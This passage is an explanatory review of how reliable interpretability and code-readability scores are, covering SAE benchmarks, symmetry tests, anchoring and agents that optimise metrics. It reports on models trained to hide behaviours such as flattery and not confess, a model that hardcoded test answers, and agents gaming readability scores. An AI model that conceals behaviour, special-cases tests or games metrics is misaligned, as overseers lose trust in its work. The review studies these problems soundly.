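In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) used artificial data to test three scores from SAEBench. The data contained 16,384 features, many of them in hierarchies where a specific feature can be active only if a more general one is. Chanin trained 35 sparse autoencoders (SAEs), measured how closely each one's directions matched those of the real features, and correlated this with the three scores.

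The first score measures how well a few SAE features can detect a concept. The second measures how far a classifier's bias falls after software removes the SAE features linked to that bias. The third measures whether removing features disrupts one concept without disrupting related ones. Each score can use more or fewer SAE features, and the table gives Spearman's rho for three settings.

| Score | Features used | Correlation with the true match |
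|---|---|---|
| Detecting a concept | 1, 4, 16 | 0.70, 0.76, 0.49 |
| Removing a bias | 10, 100, 500 | 0.65, −0.15, −0.64 |
| Disrupting one concept | 10, 100, 500 | −0.03, 0.46, 0.60 |

Detection tracked the ground truth reasonably well, but with 16 features almost every SAE was over 99% accurate, which left little room to distinguish between them. With 500 features, the bias score tended to be higher for worse SAEs. Even at its usual setting of 10, it ranked a perfect set of features below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. The disruption score looks better with more features, but it correlated even more strongly when Chanin tested it on rare features that the SAEs were too small to learn, so it was probably measuring something other than SAE quality.

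Automated interpretability scores could not be tested this way because they depend on texts that activate a feature, and the artificial features have no such texts. Chanin could check only whether the scores are repeatable and can distinguish SAEs. On one SAE, five runs averaged 0.839, and two single runs must differ by about 0.016 for the difference to be reliable. The score could not reliably distinguish four closely related types of SAE.

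### How far artificial networks resemble real ones

Anyone designing an artificial test has to decide what counts as a feature before measuring whether a method finds it. In both sets of artificial data, features are directions that add together. If a real language model stores some of its knowledge differently, a method could pass the test and still miss that knowledge.

Smaller choices in designing the artificial data also affect the results. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues made their features independent of one another, whereas real concepts often occur together. They argue that more realism would only make recovery harder, but their results for TopK ranged from 99.9% to 43% depending on how common the features were. In Chanin's tests, the bias score's correlation with the truth ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across reasonable variations of the artificial data. A score that fails on simple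 data is suspect, but a score may also pass only because it suits that particular design.

*Sparse Transformer* presents a network designed partly to address this problem. Unlike most networks with known mechanisms, it learned from natural language. The researchers have released 35 versions so that others can test whether an interpretability method finds the network's own units. But researchers know only which neurons do the computing, not what each one means. Descriptions of what the neurons mean come from the automated procedure, so the network can't serve as an independent check on that procedure.

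### Interpretability and steering

If a score identifies features that matter in a network, higher-scoring features might also be better for controlling it. Researchers can steer a language model by adding a feature's direction to the model's activity as it generates text. Strengthening a "cake" feature, for example, should make the model write more about cake.

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* compares detection scores with steering scores for 90 SAEs from three language models. A judge gave the steered text three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it included the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give 3 / (1/2 + 1 + 1) = 1.2, and a zero on any rating makes the score zero.

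SAEs with higher interpretability scores tended to steer better, but the relationship was weak (Kendall's tau 0.298, 95% interval 0.159 to 0.419). Ignoring ties, that means the SAE with the higher interpretability score also steered better in about 65% of pairs. Tau was 0.54 among the SAEs with the fewest active features and slightly negative among those with the most, although the negative results could easily be due to chance.

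These figures compare whole SAEs, so they can't be used to tell whether a feature with a high score steers better than others in the same SAE. Steering also worked poorly in general. The average steering score was between 0.13 and 0.17 out of 2, depending on the language model, so noise could be hiding a stronger relationship.

The researchers then selected features that had a large effect on the model's next word, which roughly doubled the steering scores. They report that the correlation with interpretability then vanished, at −0.069, but this figure uses each SAE's percentage improvement, not its final steering score. An SAE that goes from 0.10 to 0.30 improves by 200%, while one that goes from 0.20 to 0.40 improves by 100% and still steers better. The result therefore doesn't show that interpretability is irrelevant among the best features for steering.

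### Finding a planted behaviour

Auditing is closer to what many people want from interpretability. Researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour, then test whether an investigator finds it more often with a particular tool. Recent studies mostly use AI investigators, which can repeat the task many times. These studies test whether describable features are useful by comparing investigators with and without SAEs. Because they don't compare high-scoring SAEs with low-scoring ones, they don't test whether a higher score makes the features more useful.

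For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's interests, and not to confess to it. Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as the investigator, could talk to each model and then make ten guesses about its behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with conversation alone. The best tool, which had a second language model write varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. SAEs helped little with any type of model.

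SAEs did help in one case. A model had learned to be sceptical of AI regulation, and the investigator found this out in 1 of 16 attempts without an SAE and 8 of 16 with one. The SAE's features concerned AI governance and criticism of government, which led the investigator to ask about policy. But the researchers picked this case out of many combinations of models and tools, and the investigator succeeded in 14 or 15 attempts with each of three other tools.

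A clear description can fail to help an investigator. In another case, a model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers only for the test cases. The SAE revealed relevant features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about coding and missed the cheating. A more capable investigator might have connected these features to the cheating.

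The way researchers plant a behaviour also affects how easily a tool finds it. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, taught small language models three harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines in military conversations. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. The success of four interpretability tools still varied greatly between training methods. Habits were often harder to find when mixed into the model's original training than when added afterwards. SAEs gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main comparison.

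### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find because the extra training can leave traces of a concept unrelated to the conversation. If a model has a secret word, an investigator can look for a concept that is active in the model but absent from the text, an obvious clue that ordinary mistakes rarely leave.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations with language models. In one example, Google's Gemma 3 had to explain this function:

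```javascript
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

The call `randomNum(10, 2)` returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 answers. The misleading parameter names caused the error, which appeared in only 1 of 30 answers after the researchers renamed them to `a` and `b`.

The researchers then gave another AI model the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. In some trials, the model could also consult an SAE or one of two other tools that describe a network's activity in words. None of the tools improved its predictions. This held with three different models as the predictor, and when the researchers tried to make better use of the tools.

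The tools' output usually mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the text that caused it, but rarely connected them. The output of one tool, a natural-language autoencoder, explicitly stated the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. In the example above, a feature for "maximum and minimum" could have an excellent detection score without showing whether those words caused the error.

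Karvonen and colleagues let the predictor read the network's activity but not change it, because changing it would come close to running the experiment whose result it had to predict. Their finding therefore gives little evidence about how useful features are to someone who can switch them off and observe the effect. The predictors were also AIs, and people might use the same descriptions differently.

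Improving a tool on its own training task doesn't always make it more useful. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested such tools at different stages of their training, using tasks like catching a model that had silently made something up. Results improved on every task early in training, but some got worse with extended training.

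## Changing a network's internals without changing its behaviour

Researchers can change a neural network's weights without changing any of its outputs, much as programmers can rewrite source code without changing what it does. If this changes the network's interpretability score, the score depends on something other than the outputs. Whether that is a fault depends on what the score is supposed to measure.

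There are three standard ways to do this: reordering a layer's units, rescaling them, and rotating the activity that a transformer's layers share.

### Reordering and rescaling hidden units

A hidden unit is a neuron between a network's input and its output. Researchers can swap two hidden units in the same layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, without changing the network's behaviour, because the next layer adds up the same contributions in a different order. An average score over all the units stays the same, but a claim about "neuron 17" now refers to a different neuron.

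Rescaling works for units that use a ReLU, a common function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. If a ReLU's input becomes ten times larger, so does its output. A researcher can therefore multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias (a constant the unit adds) by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10 without changing the network's output.

Suppose a network has one input, x, and two hidden units:

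unit 1 = ReLU(x)

unit 2 = ReLU(2x − 1)

output = 3 × unit 1 + unit 2

If x is 2, the units produce 2 and 3, and the output is 3 × 2 + 3 = 9. The researcher then rescales unit 1 so that it calculates ReLU(10x) and its outgoing weight falls from 3 to 0.3. Unit 1 now produces 20, but the output, 0.3 × 20 + 3, is still 9.

Some methods rank units by the variance of their activity to decide which ones matter. The table compares the two versions of the network for inputs of 0, 1 and 2.

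| | Original | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of unit 1 | 0.67 | 66.7 |
| Variance of unit 2 | 1.56 | 1.56 |
| Unit 1: variance × squared outgoing weight | 6 | 6 |
| Unit 2: variance × squared outgoing weight | 1.56 | 1.56 |

Unit 2 has the higher variance in the original network, but unit 1 does after rescaling. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) proves that rescaling can put units in any order by variance, as long as each one varies at all. The paper's alternative measure multiplies each unit's variance by its squared outgoing weights, so the effects of rescaling cancel out. By this measure, unit 1 ranks first in both versions of the network.

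Common automated interpretability scores pass this test. Detection scores depend only on whether a unit is active, and simulation scores use a correlation, which stays the same when every activation is ten times larger.

### Rotating a transformer's shared activity

For each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer reads the list, does a calculation and adds the result to the list. A rotation turns all these lists, treated as vectors, in the same way, without changing their lengths or the angles between them. To keep the outputs the same, researchers rotate everything that layers write to the list and adjust the weights that read from it to cancel the rotation.

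Suppose the activity for one token is (1, 0), and a layer applies the weights 3 and 1 to it. The result is 3 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 3. Rotating both by 45 degrees turns the activity into (0.71, 0.71) and the weights into 1.41 and 2.83. The result is then 1.41 × 0.71 + 2.83 × 0.71, which is still 3 apart from rounding. But the number of active coordinates has risen from 1 to 2, so a score that counts them would change.

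Whether a transformer allows every rotation depends on how it normalises the list between layers. RMSNorm divides the list by its root mean square, which depends only on the list's overall size, so it divides (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) by the same number. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved that any rotation of an RMSNorm transformer leaves its outputs unchanged if researchers adjust the adjacent weights. Many versions of RMSNorm also multiply each coordinate by its own learned number. Researchers have to merge these numbers into the next layer's weights before rotating (*A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, 2026).

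LayerNorm first subtracts the list's average from every number. This turns (1, 0) into (0.5, −0.5) but turns (0.71, 0.71) into (0, 0), which erases the activity. A rotation is therefore safe only if it leaves the direction (1, 1, …, 1) in place or reverses it. Ashkboos and colleagues avoid this restriction by building the subtraction into the preceding weights, which converts the network to RMSNorm without changing its outputs.

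The 2024 paper "SliceGPT" compressed language models by rotating their internal activity so that most of it fell on some of the coordinates, then deleting the others. This removed up to 25% of the parameters of Meta's Llama 2 70B while keeping 99% of its performance on test tasks. The rotations alone did not affect performance, so the loss came from the deletions.

### Why a rotation cannot pass through a ReLU

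A ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, so its effect depends on which coordinates represent the activity. It turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If researchers first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, they get (1.41, 0), which the ReLU doesn't change. Rotating back then gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0).

In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) proved that the next layer can fully compensate for a reversible linear change made before a ReLU only if the change reorders the neurons, rescales them by positive amounts, or does both. They also transformed one layer of a small image network, froze that layer and the ones before it, and retrained the rest. The network recovered much more of its accuracy after a reordering and rescaling than after a random rotation.

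Rotating the residual stream is a useful test only for scores that depend on the stream's own coordinates. The adjusted weights cancel the rotation before the activity reaches the neurons inside each layer, so those neurons behave exactly as before and their scores cannot change.

### When a score should stay the same

A score meant to describe what a network computes must not change when the network's internals change but its behaviour doesn't, because both versions compute the same thing. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (Karasan, 2026) makes this a formal requirement. A measurement that describes a model's function must have the same value in every set of coordinates that the architecture allows.

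A score for a network's inner workings should not change under rotation, because a rotated network performs the same steps in the same order and keeps every intermediate result, only in different coordinates. Scores could reasonably differ between networks that produce the same outputs in different ways, such as one that looks up answers and another that calculates them.

A rotation may change a score for how easily people can read one presentation of a network. People will probably find a list with one active coordinate easier to read than a list with 500, just as they find code easier to read when its names make sense. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) defines interpretability relative to a particular user with limited vocabulary and time. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) also makes it depend on how the model's terms translate into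 the user's. By these definitions, a rotation could make a network less interpretable without changing what it computes.

The claim then has to be about how the network is presented. "This network is more interpretable" would become "people can describe this network's neurons more easily in the coordinates it had after training". That may be enough for a researcher, since people usually inspect networks in those coordinates.

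The two positions are closer if training favours those coordinates, because an easily described neuron then reflects how the network's computation is organised. Researchers have tested whether training does favour them by comparing single neurons with random directions.

### Single neurons and random directions

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) collected the images that most strongly activate single units of two image networks, and did the same for random directions, which mix many units together. In both cases, the images in each set seemed to share meaningful properties, such as a pen stroke in the same part of a handwritten digit. They concluded that single units were no better than random directions for finding meaning.

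Szegedy and colleagues' evidence was a few rows of images that they judged by eye. The images that most strongly activate a random direction may share something because they all activate the few units with the largest weights in that direction. The researchers acknowledged that this kind of analysis does not explain what happens for other images.

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) instead counted how many different concepts the 256 units in one layer of AlexNet, an image network, could detect. They used photographs in which people had labelled the areas showing each of about 1,200 concepts, such as lamps or the colour red. They treated a unit as a detector if the areas where it was most active overlapped enough with one concept's labelled areas.

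The count fell by 80% after a random rotation of that layer's activity, and smaller rotations caused smaller drops. The network could still work exactly as well, because the next step could first undo the rotation.

This is strong evidence against the idea that all directions are equally interpretable, at least for this layer. The method can miss units that detect concepts outside its list, but it can miss such concepts in random directions too. People accepted 71% of its labels for the layer's interpretable units, compared with 91% of labels written by people. They judged only the original units, so the experiment does not show how well people would understand the rotated ones. An extended version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), found a significant drop in both networks it tested.

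Godfrey and colleagues repeated the test to find out whether the ReLU was responsible. In a standard ResNet-50, where the activity has just passed through a ReLU, rotation reduced the number of interpretable units. In a version trained without that ReLU, the number stayed about the same. In ConvNeXt, which also has no ReLU at that point, the number rose. The two networks without the ReLU had far fewer interpretable units before rotation, which left less room for a drop, but that can't explain the rise in ConvNeXt.

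These results justify studying single neurons where a ReLU acts on each one separately. They give less reason to study single coordinates of a transformer's residual stream, which has no such function.

Training could still favour certain coordinates there, because most language models learn with Adam or a similar method. Adam adjusts the step size for each weight separately. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) shows that rotating the coordinates simply rotates the path plain gradient descent takes, but makes Adam follow a different path.

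### A count that changed with the coordinates

Karasan tested parallel analysis, a method for estimating how many components, or separate patterns, a set of activations contains. The method shuffles each coordinate's values across tokens, which breaks the links between coordinates. It then counts the components in the real data that are stronger than those in the shuffled data.

The result can depend on the coordinates even when the data contain only one pattern. Suppose half the tokens have the activity (1, 0) and half have (−1, 0). The pattern's strength, measured by its variance, is 1. Shuffling the first coordinate leaves equal numbers of 1 and −1, so the variance is still 1. Because the real pattern is no stronger than the shuffled one, the method counts zero components.

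After a 45-degree rotation, each token's activity is either (0.71, 0.71) or (−0.71, −0.71). Shuffling the two coordinates separately breaks the link between them, and with many tokens the strongest shuffled pattern has a strength of only about 0.5. The real pattern still has a strength of 1, so the method now counts one component.

Karasan studied this problem in software that uses the count to help decide whether a passage contains the evidence needed to answer a question. The study covered five small language models, three sets of questions and five rotations per model, giving 75 comparisons with 100 passages each. Karasan could use any rotation on the four RMSNorm models, but on the LayerNorm model used only those that keep the all-ones direction in place. None of the rotations changed the models' chosen words on the test prompts.

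| Test | Component counts changed | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation, full procedure | Median of 79% | Median of 26% |
| New random seed, no rotation | 74 of 1,200 | 0 of 1,200 |
| Rotation, without standardising coordinates | 1,141 of 1,200 | – |

The new seed changed only how the software shuffled the values, so this test measures how much the results vary by chance. It covered the four RMSNorm models, for which rotation changed a median of 29% of decisions. Karasan ran it only once per passage, but random shuffling is clearly not the main reason those decisions changed.

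The full procedure standardises each coordinate to the same spread, which can itself give different results after a rotation. The last test omits this step, so the strengths of the real patterns stay exactly the same, and only the shuffled data can have changed the 1,141 counts.

Most of the changes were small. In the full procedure, the median change was 2 components, from a typical count of about 39. Karasan also chose the decision cut-off using the original coordinates and kept it after each rotation. Choosing a new one each time might have prevented some of the changed decisions. But each question came with two passages, one with the evidence and one without, and rotation reversed their order in a median of 10% of cases, which no new cut-off could correct.

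Karasan also built two scores from the sizes of the activations and the angles between them, both of which rotation preserves. Rotation changed these scores by less than one ten-millionth, and they distinguished the two kinds of passage about as well as the original score did. The original score therefore gained no clear benefit from depending on the coordinates.

Any score that standardises, shuffles or counts individual coordinates could have the same problem as parallel analysis, which is not itself an interpretability score. Researchers can check for this problem without recruiting readers.

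### Scores calculated from weights alone

Some researchers use only a network's weights, and no data, to score how well its layers are trained. In *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026) tested scores of this kind with both exact and approximate transformations.

Multiplying all of one layer's weights in a ReLU network by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves the network's outputs the same. Most of the scores, however, depend on the size of a layer's weights. Multiplying a layer's weights by 10 multiplies one of these scores, the spectral norm as the paper defines it, by 100. Such rescaling can make these scores arbitrarily high or low, so their values alone cannot show how good the network is.

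Rescaling does not affect a score called alpha, which depends on the relative strengths of the patterns in a layer's weights. Its supporters say a well-trained layer should have an alpha between 2 and 6. To test this, Mason-Williams and colleagues reset one layer at a time to its values from before training, or gave it new random values. They count a change as preserving the network's function if the network remains about as accurate.

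Resetting a layer preserves a network's behaviour only approximately, and only for some layers. In 100 small networks that recognise handwritten digits, resetting the fourth layer lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points and left about 97% of predictions unchanged. Resetting the first layer lowered accuracy by 40 percentage points. In both cases, alpha often moved far outside the recommended range.

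These results are weaker evidence than the rescaling proof. Resetting a layer erases what it learned, so a score for how well that layer is trained should change, even if the rest of the network can compensate.

Two other results are clearer evidence against alpha. Giving a layer new random values reduced accuracy to roughly chance, yet alpha sometimes stayed near 5, so an alpha in the recommended range doesn't show that a network works. The researchers also trained networks with alpha held at 2 to 6, 10 to 12 or 18 to 20. All three groups reached similar accuracy, although lower than with ordinary training, so a network can work with an alpha outside the recommended range.

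Dinh and colleagues used the same rescaling argument in 2017 to challenge the idea that networks perform better on new data if small changes to their weights barely affect their errors. In response, other researchers designed measures of this sensitivity that rescaling cannot change.

### SAE features under rotation and retraining

An SAE trained on the residual stream takes the whole list of numbers as input, so its features are not tied to individual coordinates. If researchers rotate the activity and adjust the SAE's weights to match, every feature is active on the same tokens as before. Its detection, fuzzing and simulation scores therefore stay the same.

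A sparse autoencoder (SAE) fails if a network's activity is rotated and the SAE is not. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) found a similar failure across separately trained versions of a small language model. An SAE trained on one version reconstructed another version's activity less accurately than predicting the average would. After McCann fitted a single rotation between the two versions, the SAE accounted for 85% to 99% of the variation in that activity.

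McCann concludes that the versions differ by an essentially random rotation. Yet the features of their separate SAEs pointed in similar directions before any rotation, with an average similarity above 0.9. This is hard to explain, because the best match among thousands of unrelated directions in a 512-dimensional space would have a similarity of only about 0.2. One possibility is that the SAEs started from the same random values and their directions changed little in training.

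Researchers can also rotate the features themselves. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) shows that a simplified SAE without a ReLU would then reconstruct its input as well as before. A classifier that uses all the features would also work just as well. But a score based on the single best feature could fall, because a 45-degree rotation would split a signal of 1 in one feature into signals of 0.71 in each of two features.

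Standard SAE training penalises the total activity of the features as well as poor reconstruction. In this example, total activity would rise from 1 to 1.41, so the penalty favours the version with one active feature.

Even with the penalty, retraining an SAE on the same activity can produce different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random seed, which sets an SAE's starting values. In one SAE with about 131,000 features, only 30% were shared across seeds.

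In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 smaller SAEs on GPT-2. On average, a feature from one SAE reappeared in about 75% of the others, although the rate depends on how similar two directions must be to count as a match. Most features reappeared either in nearly every SAE or in almost none.

The features that kept reappearing had higher detection scores and mattered more to GPT-2's predictions. Explanations of the unstable ones were more likely to mention fragments of words. As a group, though, the unstable features covered much the same part of the activity in every SAE, so they were not just noise. The SAEs seem to have divided that part up in different ways.

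An unstable feature's interpretability score therefore partly reflects the particular training run that produced the feature. Researchers could report how often each feature reappears across several seeds along with its score, and check whether an SAE's average score stays similar across those seeds.

Training a new SAE on rotated activity could also change the features, because SAE training often uses Adam, whose solution can depend on the choice of coordinates. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) tested a different kind of rotation, in the internal coordinates of a simpler learning problem. The rotation changed Adam's solution by about a third of its size but did not make it consistently better or worse. To test the effect on SAEs, researchers would need to train several on the original activity and several on the rotated activity, then check whether SAEs differ more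 between the two groups than within each group.

### Changing explanations while keeping behaviour close

Retraining can also change how a network appears to work while its behaviour stays nearly the same. *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization* (2023) describes retraining an image network so that different pictures activated a unit most strongly, while the network's predictions stayed close to the original. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024) describes a similar method for synthetic images, which also tries to keep the network's internal activity close to the original. *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (2024) extends the concern to groups of units that work together.

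Reordering and rescaling could not do this, because the same examples still activate each unit most strongly. Retraining alters the network, so researchers have to check whether the mechanism has changed along with the explanation.

A person who sees the altered examples could give a confident but wrong description of what the unit usually does, and a test that uses only the strongest examples might not expose the mistake.

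### What an unchanged score leaves unproved

Passing a test of exact transformations shows only that a score does not depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. A score that gave every network 7 out of 10 would pass every such test, and so would the number of layers. To find out whether a score measures anything useful, researchers still have to compare it with people's results, known mechanisms and networks with random weights.

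Researchers could make any score independent of rotation by searching through all rotations and reporting the best result. But the score would measure how readable the network could be made, not how readable it is now. A large enough search might also find describable directions by chance, so researchers would need to run the same search on a random network.

A similarity score can also miss differences that matter to a ReLU network if it allows any rotation to line up the networks being compared. Godfrey and colleagues measured how similar one layer was across separately trained image networks. The similarity was 0.77 when they allowed any rotation, but 0.62 when they allowed only reorderings and rescalings that have the same effect before or after a ReLU.

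The transformations should match the part of the network being scored. For the hidden units of a ReLU layer, researchers should test reorderings and positive rescalings. For the residual stream of a transformer, they can use any rotation if the network uses RMSNorm. If it uses LayerNorm, they have to either keep the all-ones direction fixed or convert the network to RMSNorm first. They should also recalculate the score on the unchanged network with a new random seed. If the score changes as much as it did after the transformation, the new coordinates may not have caused that change.

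## What happens when a score is shown to readers or used as a target

Researchers validate a score on readers who have not seen it and on code that nobody has edited to raise it. Both conditions can fail once people use the score. Code-checking tools display scores beside the code, which can change how readers judge it. Programmers and AI agents can edit code to raise its score without making it easier to understand.

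### An invented score beside the code

People's estimates tend to stay close to a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In *The Mind Is a Powerful Place* (2020), Wyrich, Preikschat and colleagues tested whether a displayed comprehensibility score has this effect on programmers.

The analysis used results from 43 master's students in software engineering, who each worked through the same three Java methods. For five inputs per method, the students worked out what the method should return according to its documentation and what it actually returned. They then rated how hard the method was to understand, from 0 (very easy) to 10 (very hard).

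The researchers displayed a made-up value for the method's difficulty beside the code, on the same scale. One group of 20 students saw a value of 4 for every method, and the other group of 23 saw 8. To make the score believable, the researchers first showed everyone an easy example with a value of 1 and a much harder one with a value of 9. The experiment was double-blind, so the researchers did not know who was in which group until they analysed the data.

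Students who saw a 4 gave the three methods an average total of 15.4 out of 30, and those who saw an 8 gave them 20.8. The difference of 5.4 points (95% interval 2.8 to 8.0) is about 45% of the 12-point difference between the displayed totals. Every group saw a value, so the experiment can't show whether the 4 lowered ratings, the 8 raised them, or both.

The displayed value had no detectable effect on how well the students did the task. The researchers combined correctness and speed into one number:

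(correct answers / 30) × (1 − time / slowest student's time)

Both groups averaged 0.37. This is weaker evidence than the result for ratings, because the interval includes differences of up to about 0.6 standard deviations in either direction. A group that worked faster but made more mistakes could also get the same average as a slower, more careful one.

In a follow-up, Wyrich, Merz and Graziotin (2022), in *Anchoring Code Understandability Evaluations Through Task Descriptions*, gave the hint before people saw any code and added a group with no hint. The 256 participants, 50 of them professionals, each rated one snippet from 1 (very easy) to 10 (very hard). These are the students' average ratings:

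| Hint about difficulty | Easy snippet | Hard snippet |
|---|---|---|
| "3 out of 10" | 2.56 | 4.67 |
| None | 4.00 | 5.25 |
| "8 out of 10" | 3.25 | 6.22 |

The hints had a significant effect overall, and the researchers found no sign that professionals were less affected than students. Ratings of the hard snippet followed the expected order, but the easy snippet got its highest average rating from students with no hint. The easy snippet's median rating was 2 in all three groups, so a minority of high ratings probably explains the unexpected order of the averages.

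Anchoring can make a score look valid if researchers show it to developers and ask whether they agree with it. In the first experiment, ratings moved by 0.45 points for each point of difference in the displayed score. With an effect of that size, even random scores would have a correlation of about 0.41 with the ratings if they varied as much as people's own judgements. The same problem arises if a company displays a score in its programming tools and later uses its developers' ratings to check or retrain that score. Wyrich and colleagues recommend measures such as correct answers to comprehension questions wherever a study can do without ratings.

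### Improving a score by splitting lines

Developers already use code scores as targets. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) describes training code-writing models with rewards that include the score from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code for errors and poor style. Wang and Barr suggest using their readability model, BTTF, to guide the training of language models and the automatic improvement of code.

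The measurement with the most weight in BTTF is operator density, the number of operators per non-empty line. If it falls by one standard deviation, the predicted readability rises by about 8 percentile points. This line has three operators, so its density is 3:

```java
return price * count + shipping - discount;
```

An agent could lower the density by splitting the line:

```java
return price
    * count
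    + shipping
    - discount;
```

Or it could give the intermediate result a name:

```java
int subtotal = price * count;
return subtotal + shipping - discount;
```

| Version | Operators | Lines | Operator density | Longest line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 1 | 3 | 43 characters |
| Split lines | 3 | 4 | 0.75 | 15 characters |
| Named subtotal | 4 | 2 | 2 | 38 characters |

Naming the subtotal gives the reader new information, but splitting the line improves operator density far more. Splitting also shortens the longest line, which BTTF measures separately. Line breaks can make a very long expression easier to read, so the measurement has some value. But an agent that tries edits and keeps whichever raises the score most will tend to split lines rather than explain the calculation.

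### An agent guided and judged by the same score

A decompiler turns a compiled program back into source code, usually with meaningless names such as `iVar1`. *LLM Agent-Assisted Reverse Engineering with Quantitative Readability Metrics* (Archibald and Thijssen, 2026) describes an AI agent that cleans up this code.

In an early version, they rewarded the agent only for code that compiled into something structurally similar to the original program. Similarity rose from 0.5–0.7 to 0.85–0.95, but the code became harder to read. In one function, the agent replaced the variable name `result` with `rax`, the name of a storage location in the processor.

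They then developed the Quantitative Readability Score (QRS):

QRS = gate × (0.34 × familiarity + 0.33 × simplicity + 0.33 × style)

The gate is 1 if the compiled code is at least 85% similar to the original program and 0.1 otherwise. Familiarity is based on surprisal, and simplicity on branching, nesting and length. Style is based on the number of faults, such as meaningless names and unexplained numbers, per line. After each round, the agent received its scores and advice on the weakest part.

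Archibald and Thijssen tested the system on 210 simple C programs generated for the test. The average QRS rose by 0.420, or by 0.509 when the agent could also run commands such as the compiler.

Much of that gain may have nothing to do with readability. None of the decompiled code compiled at first, so every program started with a gate of 0.1. If the agent fixes the compiler errors and passes the gate while the bracketed part of the formula stays at 0.55, QRS rises by 0.495, from 0.055 to 0.55, with no improvement in readability. Archibald and Thijssen report that most of the increase came from similarity and style, while familiarity and simplicity changed much less.

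The style part has the same weakness as operator density. A function with 6 faults in 12 lines gets 1 − 6/12 = 0.5 for style. Spreading the same code over 24 lines raises this to 0.75, which adds about 0.08 to QRS if the gate is open. The penalty for extra length subtracts only 0.004. The added line breaks wouldn't close the gate, because they normally don't change the compiled program. Archibald and Thijssen don't report that their agent did this, but they warn designers to assume that models can learn how such a score works.

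They acknowledge that using QRS both to guide the agent and to judge its output is circular. A higher QRS shows that the agent optimised for it, not that an analyst can read the code more easily. They leave testing with people to future work and call QRS a "structured proxy for readability" until then.

LINT tests whether a language model can rebuild a program from an explanation. Bashir and colleagues warn that if LINT became an objective, the system could learn to ignore the rule against step-by-step programming instructions in explanations. An explanation could then restate the program and get a high score, however confusing the program was. The researchers suggest using LINT to assess finished programs and inform design decisions instead. That is safer, but a team that repeatedly keeps the design with the highest LINT score is still optimising for it, though more slowly.

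Interpretability scores for neural networks could have similar loopholes. For example, a network trained to maximise its detection score could end up with many features that respond to single words. Such features are easy to describe, but they may not help anyone understand the network's behaviour.

### What agents do when they try to improve readability

In *Do AI Agents Really Improve Code Readability?*, Horikawa, Horikawa and colleagues (2026) searched 1.38 million commits (saved sets of changes) made by coding agents. Only 4,115 (0.3%) had a message that mentioned readability, clarity or a similar aim. The true share could be higher, because agents may also improve readability without saying so.

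The researchers then compared the code before and after 403 of these commits, all in Python projects. The Maintainability Index, which combines length, cyclomatic complexity and Halstead volume, got worse in 56.1% of them, although the median drop was only 0.12 points. Cyclomatic complexity rose in 42.7% and fell in 9.7%. The number of lines rose in 71.5%, and the median change across all the commits was an increase of 6 lines.

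Horikawa and colleagues conclude that these commits often reduce code quality. But nobody tested readers, so helpful edits may instead be worsening the scores. For instance, adding a missing explanation makes a file longer. Some commits also included unrelated changes, which may account for part of the added complexity.

The researchers recommend adding agents that reject changes when measures such as length and Halstead complexity get worse. This would prevent some bad edits, but it would also turn scores with little human validation into targets. A coding agent could then get its changes accepted by deleting useful explanations.

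In *Improving Code Comprehension through Cognitive-Load Aware Automated Refactoring for Novice Programmers*, Saha, Al Hasan and colleagues (2026) told a language model to rewrite programs so that each function had 7 complexity points or fewer, with points for branches, loops and nesting. Ten first-semester students studied the original programs, and ten others studied both the originals and the rewritten versions. The second group rated their own understanding higher. They averaged 3.90 out of 5 for identifying what each function does and 3.80 for understanding the program's purpose, compared with 2.97 and 3.23 in the first group.

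These gains are encouraging but hard to attribute to the simpler code. The second group saw both versions of each program, and some of them praised the explanations and examples that came with the new one. The groups were also small, and students often overestimate how well they understand code. A better test would show one group only the original and the other only the rewritten version, without explanations, and ask both to predict the output.

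### The case for optimising anyway

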